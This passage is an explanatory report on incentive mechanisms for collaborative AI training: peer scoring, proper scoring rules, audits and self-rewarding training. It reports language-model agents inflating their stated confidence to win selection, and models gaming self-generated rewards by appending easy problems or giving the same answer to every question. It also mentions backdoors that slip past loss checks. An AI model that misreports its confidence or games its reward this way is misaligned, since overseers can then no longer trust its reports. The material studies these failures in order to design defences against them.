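In a simulation, a peer that trained on twice as much text as the others soon earned a higher rating. On three benchmarks, the model from the live run scored within half a point of a conventionally trained one. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). At least 70 peers contributed over the run. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet accepted an average of 16.9.

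The larger model scored 67.1% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with the larger model in 2023 or 2024. The run shows that strangers can train a large model together under these checks. It doesn't show how much cheating Gauntlet prevented, because there was no comparison run without it. The number of rejected updates doesn't show this either, since the system deliberately keeps more peers than it has places for.

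Gauntlet works partly because the training data is public, so the validator can assign data to peers and test them on it. It could not do this with hospital records. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the loss test may miss some malicious behaviour. For example, a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase, might not change the loss on random text at all. The paper also acknowledges that a single oversized update could do damage before the peer's score falls, so the system rescales the updates before combining them.

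Other projects split the model so that each participant runs only some of its layers. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes checks for this arrangement and tests them against more than 75 attack set-ups. The checks caught the most damaging attacks more often than the weak ones, some of which went undetected. Designing incentive rules that resist manipulation and are efficient enough to enforce in real time is still an open problem, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*. The paper adds that the same work is worth far more at a critical stage of training than after progress has levelled off, so fair payment must also depend on timing.

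Contributors must also trust whoever does the measuring. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest token deposit chose the list of top peers. In April 2026 Covenant AI, which developed Gauntlet, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, the company alleged that one person still had authority over the network. The dispute was about governance, and The Block doesn't suggest that anyone had falsified scores.

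### What a proof of computation shows

A proof of computation lets a contributor show that it ran a specified calculation on specified inputs. Some methods use cryptography, and others have a checker repeat part of the training. Either can catch a contributor that skipped the training or made up its result.

Neither can show that the input data was good. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans and copies each one nine times, or invents 900 more. It can then prove that it trained on 1,000 records, but the proof doesn't show whether the scans came from real patients, the labels are right or the records repeat. Someone has to check the data at its source to find that out.

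The problem disappears if everyone already knows the data. *PoGO* (2025) describes a blockchain in which each new block must include publicly verifiable evidence that a participant lowered the loss on a known dataset. But Lidin and colleagues (2025) point out that a peer may improve on the prescribed method, for example by training on more data than it was asked to. Even with known data, a check for the exact calculation would reject that work, while Gauntlet would reward it.

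### Letting contributors rank their own work

Contributors often know things about their work that outside tests can't easily measure. The isotonic mechanism uses some of this knowledge but leaves the scoring to independent reviewers. Researchers rank their own paper submissions from best to worst, and the mechanism then adjusts the review scores to be consistent with that ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

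Suppose reviewers give an author's two papers 7 and 4. If the author ranks the first paper higher, the scores stay the same, but if the author ranks the second higher, both papers get 5.5. The total is 11 either way, so an author can move points between papers but can't raise their average. This removes the simplest form of misreporting, in which a contributor claims that all its work is excellent.

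The statistician Weijie Su proved that an honest ranking is an author's best choice under three conditions. The author must know the true order of the papers, and the reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for every paper. The author's benefit must also be a sum over the papers, in which each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before (a convex function). If only one author ranks each paper, the guarantee holds whatever other authors do. With co-authors, averaging the scores that result from their different rankings can break the guarantee.

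The third condition is the most fragile. In the example, the author expects scores of 7 and 4, and the false ranking would change both to 5.5. If a paper's value to its author is the square of its score, the honest ranking yields 49 + 16 = 65, while the false one yields 2 × 30.25 = 60.5. But suppose the author cares only about acceptance, and the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 5. The author would then gain by lying, because the false ranking gets both papers accepted and the honest one gets only one accepted.

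Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions. For each paper, they took one review score at random, adjusted it using the ranking, and compared the raw and adjusted scores with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjusted scores were closer to that average, and the difference was significant at the 99% level. The improvement was greater for authors with more papers.

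The authors' rankings were modestly informative. Their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a scale of 1 to 10, and their bottom-ranked papers averaged 4.50. For 42.2% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one.

The organisers told authors that their rankings would not affect decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether authors would stay honest if the rankings counted. Only 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it affected decisions. Su and colleagues therefore recommend low-risk uses, such as identifying papers that need an extra reviewer.

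## Scoring rules that reward honest reports when outcomes can be checked

When answers can later be checked, a pipeline can use contributors' stated confidence instead of estimating their reliability itself. Each contributor reports a confidence level and is paid according to how the answer turns out. If the payment formula is a proper scoring rule, contributors maximize their expected payment by reporting what they actually believe. This guarantee holds only when the payment is their sole reward. In many pipelines, the reports also determine whose work gets used, and the formula then has to be adjusted.

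### The Brier and logarithmic rules

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) warned that a weather forecaster who is scored may start "playing the system" by forecasting whatever scores well instead of what the forecaster expects. Brier proposed penalizing probability forecasts by the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. If r is the reported probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the Brier loss is (r − y)². A report of 0.9 therefore loses 0.01 on a right answer and 0.81 on a wrong one. Brier's original version also adds the matching term for the opposite outcome, which doubles every loss.

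Suppose the contributor's private belief is p. Its expected loss from reporting r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Both sides multiply out to r² − 2pr + p. On the right, p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Only the honest report minimizes the expected loss, so the rule is strictly proper, and exaggerating by d raises the expected loss by d². A contributor with a belief of 0.6 expects to lose 0.24 if it reports honestly and 0.33 if it reports 0.9, a difference of 0.09, or (0.3)².

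The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, scores a contributor by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. With a belief of 0.6, the expected loss is 0.67 for an honest report and 0.98 for a report of 0.9. The two rules differ most when a contributor is confident and wrong. Under the logarithmic rule, a wrong report made with 99.9% confidence loses 6.9, and one made with 100% confidence loses an infinite amount. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, so it is easier to turn into a payment.

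Many natural-looking formulas are not proper. The linear score, for example, is the probability that the contributor gave to what happened. A contributor who believes an event has probability 0.6 and reports r will score 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r on average, so the best report is 1 rather than 0.6. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against this score and several others that forecasters have used.

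Their warning about skill scores matters for any pipeline that compares contributors who answered different questions. A skill score divides a contributor's loss by a simple baseline's loss to adjust for difficulty, and it is generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. Suppose the baseline always gives a 20% chance, so it loses 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. For a contributor judged on a single event, losses then count sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen. A contributor whose actual estimate is 60% gets the best expected score by reporting about 9%. The distortion fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's loss instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because the contributor's report doesn't affect the baseline's loss.

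All proper rules share a structure that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971. When an honest contributor's expected score is plotted against its belief, the curve is convex (it bends upwards). If the contributor reports r instead, its expected score is the height, at its actual belief, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. That line never rises above the curve, so no false report has a higher expected score than an honest one. For the Brier rule, the curve is −p(1 − p), where p is the belief. A contributor with a belief of 0.6 has an expected score of −0.24 if it reports honestly and −0.33 if it reports 0.9. A designer can choose where the curve bends most sharply, and so which false reports lower the expected score most.

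Proper rules also exist for contributors that report a measurement and its error variance. Gneiting and Raftery show that one published criterion, whose penalty is the squared error plus the reported variance, is improper because a contributor always does best by claiming a variance of zero. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a bell-shaped forecast is half the logarithm of the reported variance plus the squared error divided by twice that variance. For the instrument described earlier, whose true variance is 4 but whose owner claims 0.25, the average penalty is 1.19 for the honest report and 7.31 for the false one.

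### Why calibration is not enough

The Brier loss also rewards reports that separate right answers from wrong ones. Brier pointed out that calibration alone doesn't ensure this. The calibrated contributor that writes 70% beside every answer has an average loss of 0.21. Another contributor might write 90% beside 60 of its 100 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% beside the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is as well calibrated and right as often, but its average loss is 0.15.

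A lower Brier loss doesn't guarantee a better choice between contributors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of six language-model agents that searched for web documents to answer a query. A coordinator used the documents from the two agents that reported the most confidence. When the agents first revised their confidence together, their average Brier loss fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the documents the coordinator used, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. The revised confidence reports were more accurate on average but less useful for identifying the agent with the best documents.

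A proper scoring rule doesn't correct honest mistakes either. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier published, it rained only about half the time when the forecast gave a chance of at least 80%. The score gives such a forecaster a reason to improve, and in the meantime the pipeline can use the record of past forecasts and outcomes to adjust the forecaster's figures.

### Conditions for the guarantee

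Honest reporting under a strictly proper rule is incentive compatible in the stronger sense, since it is the best choice whatever other contributors do. This holds under three conditions:

- The pipeline eventually observes the outcome, at least for a random sample of reports.
- The contributor's whole payoff is the score, or rises in a straight line with it.
- The contributor is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff.

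Without outcomes, the pipeline can only compare contributors' reports with one another, as peer prediction does, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

Bonuses often break the second condition. Suppose a contributor scores 1 minus its Brier loss on each answer, and a manager adds a bonus whenever the score exceeds 0.9. A contributor that is 60% confident in an answer can't earn the bonus by reporting 0.6, because even a right answer would score only 0.84. If it reports 0.7 instead, a right answer scores 0.91, so it can expect to earn the bonus 60% of the time. A prize for first place on a leaderboard causes a similar problem, because a cautious contributor rarely comes first.

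Risk aversion moves reports towards 0.5. Under the same payment rule, a contributor with a belief of 0.6 that reports honestly earns either 0.84 or 0.64, for an average of 0.76. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. A contributor that would give up 0.01 on average for a guaranteed payment will therefore report 0.5. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a rule can be proper for risk-neutral contributors but not for risk-averse ones. One fix is to pay in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize, with the number of tickets set by the score. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so a contributor that wants the prize has no reason to move its report towards 0.5.

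### Paying on a random audit

If checking every answer is too expensive, a pipeline can audit each report with probability ε, paying the score divided by ε when it audits and nothing otherwise. A score of S then pays S/ε with probability ε, so the average payment is still S. This is true for every possible report, so the honest one still earns the highest average payment.

However, the payment becomes much less predictable. Its variance is the average of S² divided by ε, minus the square of the average of S. With an audit rate of 10%, the contributor with a belief of 0.6 gets 8.4 or 6.4 if the pipeline audits it and nothing otherwise. The average is still 0.76, but the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 2.3. A contributor that dislikes risk may then stop contributing or distort its reports.

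The pipeline can reduce the risk without changing the incentive by paying every contributor 1 in advance and deducting ten times the Brier loss when it audits. The average payment is again 0.76, but the standard deviation is only 0.8. However, an audited contributor may owe money, which paid raters are unlikely to accept.

Zhou and colleagues measured how sparse audits affect a more elaborate payment scheme, described below. At a 10% audit rate, the variance of payments was 15.4 times the full-audit level in the web-search task and 30.1 times in a database task. With six agents at that rate, more than half of rounds had no audit. Audit-free rounds nearly disappeared at a rate of about 70%, but auditing that often saves little.

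The chance of an audit should not depend on the report. If the pipeline checks confident claims more often, contributors can avoid checks by claiming less. For example, if the chance of an audit equals the reported probability and the pipeline applies the plain Brier loss at each audit, a report of zero is never penalized. Dividing the loss by the chance of an audit would correct the average penalty for every report that has some chance of an audit, but rare audits would carry enormous penalties.

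*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined this problem for models that report which factors influenced their answers. In 600 simulated cases, it calculated which report would score highest. When the chance of an audit was higher for reports that claimed more influence, hiding factors scored highest in 39.7% of cases under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. When the chance was the same for every report, honest reports always scored highest. With at least a 10% chance of an audit guaranteed for every report, honest reports scored highest in 98.4% of cases.

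Audits must also cover the answers that the pipeline didn't use. Suppose it uses only answers with a reported confidence of at least 0.75 and scores those alone, awarding 1 minus the Brier loss. A contributor with a belief of 0.60 gets nothing if it reports honestly but 0.74 on average if it reports 0.75, so it has an incentive to inflate its confidence. If the pipeline deducts the Brier loss instead, the incentive reverses. A contributor with a belief of 0.80 would lose 0.16 on average by reporting honestly and nothing by reporting 0.74, so it has an incentive to underreport, and the pipeline would then miss a good answer.

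Auditing unused work is possible when the answer already exists and someone can check it. It is harder when the outcome depends on the decision. For example, a laboratory that funds one of two experiments never learns how the other would have gone. Earlier research, summarised in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), found that to keep reports honest in this case, the decision maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and so must sometimes choose one that looks worse.

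### When the score also decides who is selected

The guarantee most often breaks when the pipeline uses the report for selection as well as scoring. A contributor may value selection for the fee, influence or extra work it brings. Let b be this value and η the weight on the score. The contributor then earns η × (1 − Brier loss), plus b if the pipeline selects it.

Suppose the contributor would miss the cutoff by reporting its private belief but would pass by adding d. The exaggeration costs ηd² in expected score and gains b. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that inflating pays whenever

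b > ηd²

For example, suppose selection is worth b = 0.05, the score has a weight of η = 1, and a contributor with a belief of 0.60 faces a cutoff of 0.75. By exaggerating by 0.15, the contributor loses 0.0225 from the score and gains 0.05 from selection, a net gain of 0.0275. Exaggeration is worthwhile up to √(b/η), or about 0.22 here. Every contributor with a belief between about 0.53 and 0.75 will therefore report 0.75, so their reports no longer distinguish them.

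Raising the weight on the score reduces exaggeration only slowly, because a contributor gets the whole benefit on reaching the cutoff, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. Halving the largest worthwhile exaggeration takes four times the weight, and no finite weight eliminates it. A weight of 2.3 would deter the contributor whose belief is 0.60, but one whose belief is 0.74 needs to add only 0.01 to reach the cutoff, and deterring that would take a weight of more than 500.

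Scoring works much better when contributors' true reliability is far from the cutoff. In the Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues, the agent earned a fee of 0.10 for each task and had a 15% chance of success on hard ones, while the user wanted to delegate only when the chance was above 60%. If the agent had to report a probability, it would have to exaggerate by 45 percentage points to claim 60% on a hard task. A Brier score with a weight of 0.5 would lower its expected payoff by 0.101 for doing so, slightly more than the fee. But the user would also have to test the agent on some of the tasks it turned down.

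### How language models responded to selection

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models inflate their confidence in this situation. They used 200 web-search queries, each with six agents and two places. The agents ran on two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They fixed each agent's documents and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence figure under different payoffs. As a control, they asked again with no incentive.

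When selection was the only reward, confidence rose by 0.218 relative to the control, and 95.8% of the agents that started below the cutoff now reported enough confidence to cross it. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of those agents still crossed the cutoff.

These results come from a setting that strongly favored misreporting. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so the penalty for exaggerating could never exceed the benefit of selection. By the formula, practically every agent below the cutoff should have inflated its report. About half didn't, which suggests that the models were responding to the presence of a penalty without working out its size. In a separate test, agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. With the Brier score in place, 75.3% of agents below the cutoff then reported values above it. A modest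 selection benefit would probably cause less inflation, but a pipeline can't rely on contributors failing to work out which report benefits them most.

In a simulation in which every agent made the report that maximized its reward, the DeepSeek agents had by far the most accurate beliefs. But under the Brier score, their reports differed from those beliefs by 0.67 on average, compared with about 0.20 for the Qwen agents. Zhou and colleagues caution that the gap depends on how far each belief was from the cutoff, so it is not evidence that one model is more dishonest than another.

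### Hiding or raising the cutoff

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, found that keeping the cutoff secret weakens the incentive to inflate reports but doesn't remove it. Suppose a contributor with a belief of 0.70 knows only that the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. Each extra 0.01 in its report then adds five percentage points to its chance of selection. With a benefit of 0.05 and a weight of 1, its best report is 0.825. Selecting contributors at random, with a chance that rises steadily over the same range, has the same effect on reports and also makes the pipeline pass over some of the better answers.

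Lovén and Tarkoma propose raising the cutoff to allow for the exaggeration. Suppose a pipeline should accept only answers with a true belief of at least 0.75. Since no contributor in the example will exaggerate by more than 0.224, the pipeline sets the cutoff at 0.974. A contributor with a belief of 0.75 would break even by reporting 0.974, while one with a lower belief would lose and one with a higher belief would gain. The pipeline therefore accepts exactly the answers it should. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a cutoff works for every strictly proper score and any mix of beliefs among contributors, as long as the benefit is small enough.

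In the example, the method works only if the benefit is at most 0.0625, because a larger benefit would require a bar above 1, which nobody can report. The pipeline also needs to know the benefit, and it can no longer use the reports as probabilities, because every accepted contributor with a belief below 0.974 reports the same number. The method suits a fixed bar for permission to act, but it fits less well when contributors compete for a few places, because their rivals' reports then determine the cutoff.

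### Cancelling the benefit of selection

Boutilier's own remedy removes the motive to cross the cutoff. The original example is a company that asks the head of a division to forecast demand for a new product. The head wants the company to develop the product, so paying for accuracy alone won't produce an honest forecast. Applied to a training pipeline, compensated scoring has four steps:

1. The pipeline works out b, the value of selection to the contributor.
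2. It selects contributors by their reports.
3. It deducts b from the payment of each contributor it selects.
4. It pays everyone a Brier score, or audits a random sample and divides their scores by the audit probability.

A selected contributor gains b from selection and loses b in step 3, so its net reward depends only on its Brier score. In the example, the contributor with a belief of 0.60 earns 0.76 on average by reporting honestly. If it reports 0.75, its average score falls to 0.7375, and the 0.05 deduction cancels the 0.05 benefit from selection.

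Boutilier also proves that any payment that makes honesty the best choice must equal a proper score minus the contributor's own benefit from the decision. Switching to another proper score therefore won't fix a pipeline that ignores this benefit. The pipeline's operators don't have to publish its cutoff, though. They can promise to deduct the benefit of whatever decision they make, and the contributor can check the deduction afterwards.

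Deductions may drive contributors away. The pipeline can instead pay b to each contributor it doesn't select, which keeps the same difference in payment between being selected and not being selected. Contributors will be happier, but with six contributors and two places, the pipeline has to pay b four times every round. Boutilier advises seeking forecasts from people who have a small stake in the decision or whose interests mostly match the decision maker's, since they need little compensation.

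The hardest step is estimating b. If the pipeline deducts 0.045 when the benefit is actually 0.05, a benefit of 0.005 remains. Removing 90% of the benefit therefore reduces the largest worthwhile exaggeration by only about two-thirds, from 0.22 to 0.07 (√0.005). If the pipeline deducts too much, contributors just above the cutoff gain by understating their confidence. When the benefit is uncertain, Boutilier suggests a score whose curve bends most sharply near the cutoffs where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

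### Charging for displaced contributors

The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism of Zhou and colleagues adds a further deterrent. It makes each selected contributor pay for what the others lost by its selection, and rewards it if its work turns out well. The procedure is as follows:

1. The pipeline fills the places so as to maximise the total reported chance of success, counting higher-ranked places for more.
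2. It deducts the benefit b from each selected contributor, as in compensated scoring.
3. It calculates how well the other contributors would have done, by their own reports, if the selected contributor had not taken part. The contributor pays the difference between this and how well they did with it there.
4. It audits a random sample of all contributors. A selected contributor whose answer proves right receives the value of its place, divided by the audit probability.
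5. Every audited contributor, selected or not, receives a Brier score divided by the audit probability.

When there is only one place, the charge in step 3 is the highest rival report. A second-price auction works the same way: the winner pays the highest losing bid, and so has no reason to bid more than the item is worth to them.

Suppose a right answer in the place is worth 1, and the contributor with a belief of 0.60 faces a rival that reports 0.75. If it reports just over 0.75, it takes the place and expects to receive 0.60 for a right answer, but it pays 0.75 for displacing the rival. It loses 0.15 on the exchange and another 0.0225 on the Brier score. Its average payoff under each scheme, with b = 0.05 and η = 1, is as follows:

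| Scheme | Honest report of 0.60 | Report just over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit only | 0 | 0.05 |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.76 | 0.7875 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.76 | 0.7375 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.76 | 0.5875 |

The difference is greatest close to the cutoff. A contributor with a belief of 0.74 would lose only 0.0001 by crossing it under compensated scoring, but about 0.0101 under Audited Pivot Scoring. This is because the loss from displacing a better rival grows in proportion to the gap rather than its square.

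The Brier score is still necessary because without it, a contributor receives the same payment for every report that leads to the same selection, and so has no reason to give an exact probability. In one simulated case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without reducing its payment. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with the score included, honesty is the single best choice whatever the others report, provided that contributors are risk neutral, care only about the current round and receive no benefit that the pipeline hasn't deducted.

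### How the two repairs performed

Zhou and colleagues tested both repairs on the 200 web-search queries, using the tool that showed agents the expected payoff of each report. The tool didn't mark the best report, and the agents made the final choice. Compensated scoring led to exactly the selection that honest reports would have given on 92.5% of queries, Audited Pivot Scoring did so on 85.5%, and an ordinary Brier score did so on none. The share of agents below the cutoff that crossed it fell from 75.3% to 2.1% with compensated scoring and to 0.8% with Audited Pivot Scoring.

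The simpler method therefore reproduced the full selection better, although the more complex one let slightly fewer agents cross the cutoff. Neither result shows what models would do without the tool, and *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* gives a reason for doubt. Its models nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff when the researchers listed the payoffs, but they chose honesty much less often when they had to infer from a description of the rules that it had the highest payoff. A designer who adopts either repair should show contributors the payoff for each report.

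In simulations where agents always found their best report, both repairs reproduced the honest selection every time. When small random errors made agents misjudge their payoffs, the pivot charge reduced the share of reports that changed the selection from 18.6% under compensated scoring to 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. Raising the weight on the Brier score could close this gap, but the weight would have to be about eight times the original, which would multiply the Brier score's part of the audit variance by 64.

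Misreporting also made the final diagnoses less accurate. In a second simulation, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and the system forwarded the findings of two. It found the causes in 62.7% of cases with an ordinary Brier score and in 90.7% with Audited Pivot Scoring. Compensated scoring was equally good at selecting the agents that honest reports would have selected, so the improvement in this task came from removing the incentive to inflate reports, not from the pivot charge.

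Both repairs are sensitive to errors in the assumed benefit. When the true benefit differed from the assumed one by 5%, exact matches fell from 100% to 46.5% under Audited Pivot Scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring. Selection was worth 1, so by the formula a 5% underestimate left a benefit of 0.05, enough to make exaggerating by up to 0.22 worthwhile under compensated scoring. With the pivot charge and a single place worth 1, the limit would be just under 0.05. But several agents may be closer together than that, so even a small exaggeration can change who wins.

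People running a real pipeline will rarely know the value of selection to a contributor to within 5%. They can know it when they control the benefit and can price it, as with a fee or a quota of future tasks. Otherwise, it may be easier to reduce the benefit than to measure it, for example by paying selected and unselected contributors the same fee.

### Collusion, outside benefits and the choice of what to submit

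Contributors can still profit by coordinating. Suppose two compete for one place under Audited Pivot Scoring, with beliefs of 0.75 and 0.60. If both report honestly, the first wins and pays 0.60. If the second reports 0.30 instead, the first still wins but pays only 0.30. The false report costs the second contributor 0.09 in Brier score and saves the first 0.30, so they can share a gain of 0.21. This works even if every audit is accurate, and a company that enters several agents can do it without an agreement.

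The pipeline also can't deduct outside benefits that it can't observe, such as the publicity or contract a company may gain when its model wins most of the places. Nor do the proofs cover a contributor that accepts a loss today to build a reputation, because they assume that contributors care only about the current round. The pipeline may also owe more in scores than it collects in charges, and Zhou and colleagues leave the problem of a fixed budget to later work.

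Finally, the guarantees apply to a report about work that already exists. If contributors know the payment rule before they start, they can choose work whose outcome is easy to predict. Under a Brier score alone, a contributor who deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence earns the full payment of 1, while one who makes an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success and reports 60% confidence earns 0.76 on average. A pipeline therefore has to pay for the quality of the work as well as the accuracy of the report, and give quality enough weight that an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate failure.

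## Using a model's own judgement as its training reward

Scoring rules only work if somebody eventually checks the outcome. Many questions a language model could train on have no answer key, so some pipelines use the model's own judgement of its answers as the whole reward. The model is then a contributor that is rewarded for giving itself high scores, with no outside check.

When a model's own judgement is the reward, that reward can be a grade the model gives itself, its certainty about the words it writes, or a vote among its own answers. Training on such a reward often improves the model at first and then makes it worse, while the reward stays high. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) and *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) study different rewards, but both describe runs in which accuracy rose early and later fell.

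### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on its own grades. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each instruction.
2. The same model grades every answer out of five, adding points for qualities such as relevance and completeness.
3. The pipeline pairs answers that got higher grades with answers that got lower ones.
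4. An update makes the higher-graded answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, and the new model starts the next round.

After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a leaderboard for following instructions, and it had also become better at grading. But *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-grading methods performed poorly in mathematics, perhaps because a model that can't solve a problem often can't spot the error in a wrong solution either.

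*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version of self-rewarding training in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The target for each round is to double the gap between two answers' log-probabilities, which squares the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If training meets this target exactly, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not that answer is correct.

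### Rewarding certainty

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards a model for making those probabilities unequal. For one step, with a vocabulary of V tokens and a probability p_j for token j, the self-certainty is

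−(1/V) × Σ log(V × p_j)

and an answer's score is the average over its steps. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, equal probabilities score 0, a 90/10 split scores 0.51 and a 99/1 split scores 1.61. Whether the likelier token is the right one doesn't enter the formula.

In training, the model writes seven solutions to each problem. The pipeline computes their self-certainty, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. It then makes the solutions with above-average certainty more likely. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, in this way on 7,500 maths problems, and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers:

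| Test | Before training | Trained on certainty | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

The copy trained with the certainty reward scored nearly as well in maths as the copy trained with the answer key, and better on code, which neither had trained on. But some of the gains from this kind of reward come from learning to present answers properly. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths, largely because before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

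Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and two newer Qwen models on the same 7,500 problems, using self-certainty and two closely related rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined. On 500 test problems, Qwen2.5-3B began with 260 answers that were both right and in the required format. It had 288 after 20 updates and 261 after 40. The number of right answers in any format was 291 at the start, 289 after 20 updates and 261 after 40. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261.) The early improvement was therefore entirely in formatting, and accuracy later fell because the model got fewer problems right.

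The proposed explanation is that the reward first reduces the model's unhelpful hesitation, then makes it overconfident. In one model, the frequency of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of course in the reasoning, fell by more than a third over 80 updates. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little, while one trained heavily on mathematics kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues reported stable training with a very similar set-up, so it is hard to predict how long the gains will last. Their method failed, however, when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the certainty scores. Within about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append an easy, already-solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Using scores from the current model, which changed along with its answers, prevented this.

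### Taking the majority answer as correct

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, trains a model on the test questions without showing it the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the pipeline treats the most common final answer as correct. The model is then trained on 32 of those responses, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the majority answer and 0 for the rest. In the next round, the updated model writes the responses that determine the majority answer.

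Using the model's own judgement as its training reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500 but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Results also varied between models. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on the competition fell from 0.8% to zero.

Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward for ordinary training and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it hadn't seen. With two of their three training sets, it did about as well as a copy trained on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy again rose as fast as with correct answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually achieved.

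The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example. After 846 updates on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to two unrelated problems, even though its working for one of them had correctly found that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. All its responses agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

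### How the reward treats right and wrong majorities

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times, and its most common answer to each makes up 60% of its responses. That answer is right on 70 questions. On the other 30, it is wrong, and 30% of the responses are right. A single response is therefore right 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% of the time, while a majority vote is right on 70% of questions.

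In ten responses to one of the 30 questions, the six that share the wrong answer get a reward of 1, and the other four, including three that are right, get 0. The average reward is 0.6, so training pushes the wrong answer up with a strength of 0.4 and the right one down with a strength of 0.6. On the other 70 questions, the same arithmetic favours the right answer. The middle column below shows the result if training continues until the model always gives its original majority answer. The last column shows a model that gives one fixed answer to every question.

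| | Before training | Always the majority answer | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 70 questions | 60% | 100% | About 0% |
| Accuracy on the 30 questions | 30% | 0% | About 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 51% | 70% | About 0% |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The reward doesn't show whether a model has improved by 19 points or become useless. Even the improved model no longer gets any of the 30 questions right, and gives the same wrong answer to each one every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single question, the probability of the most common answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

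### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The example treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. In practice, training can exceed the limit the example implies. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that Zuo and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of the majority vote itself on MATH500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so some questions must have gone from a wrong majority to a right one.

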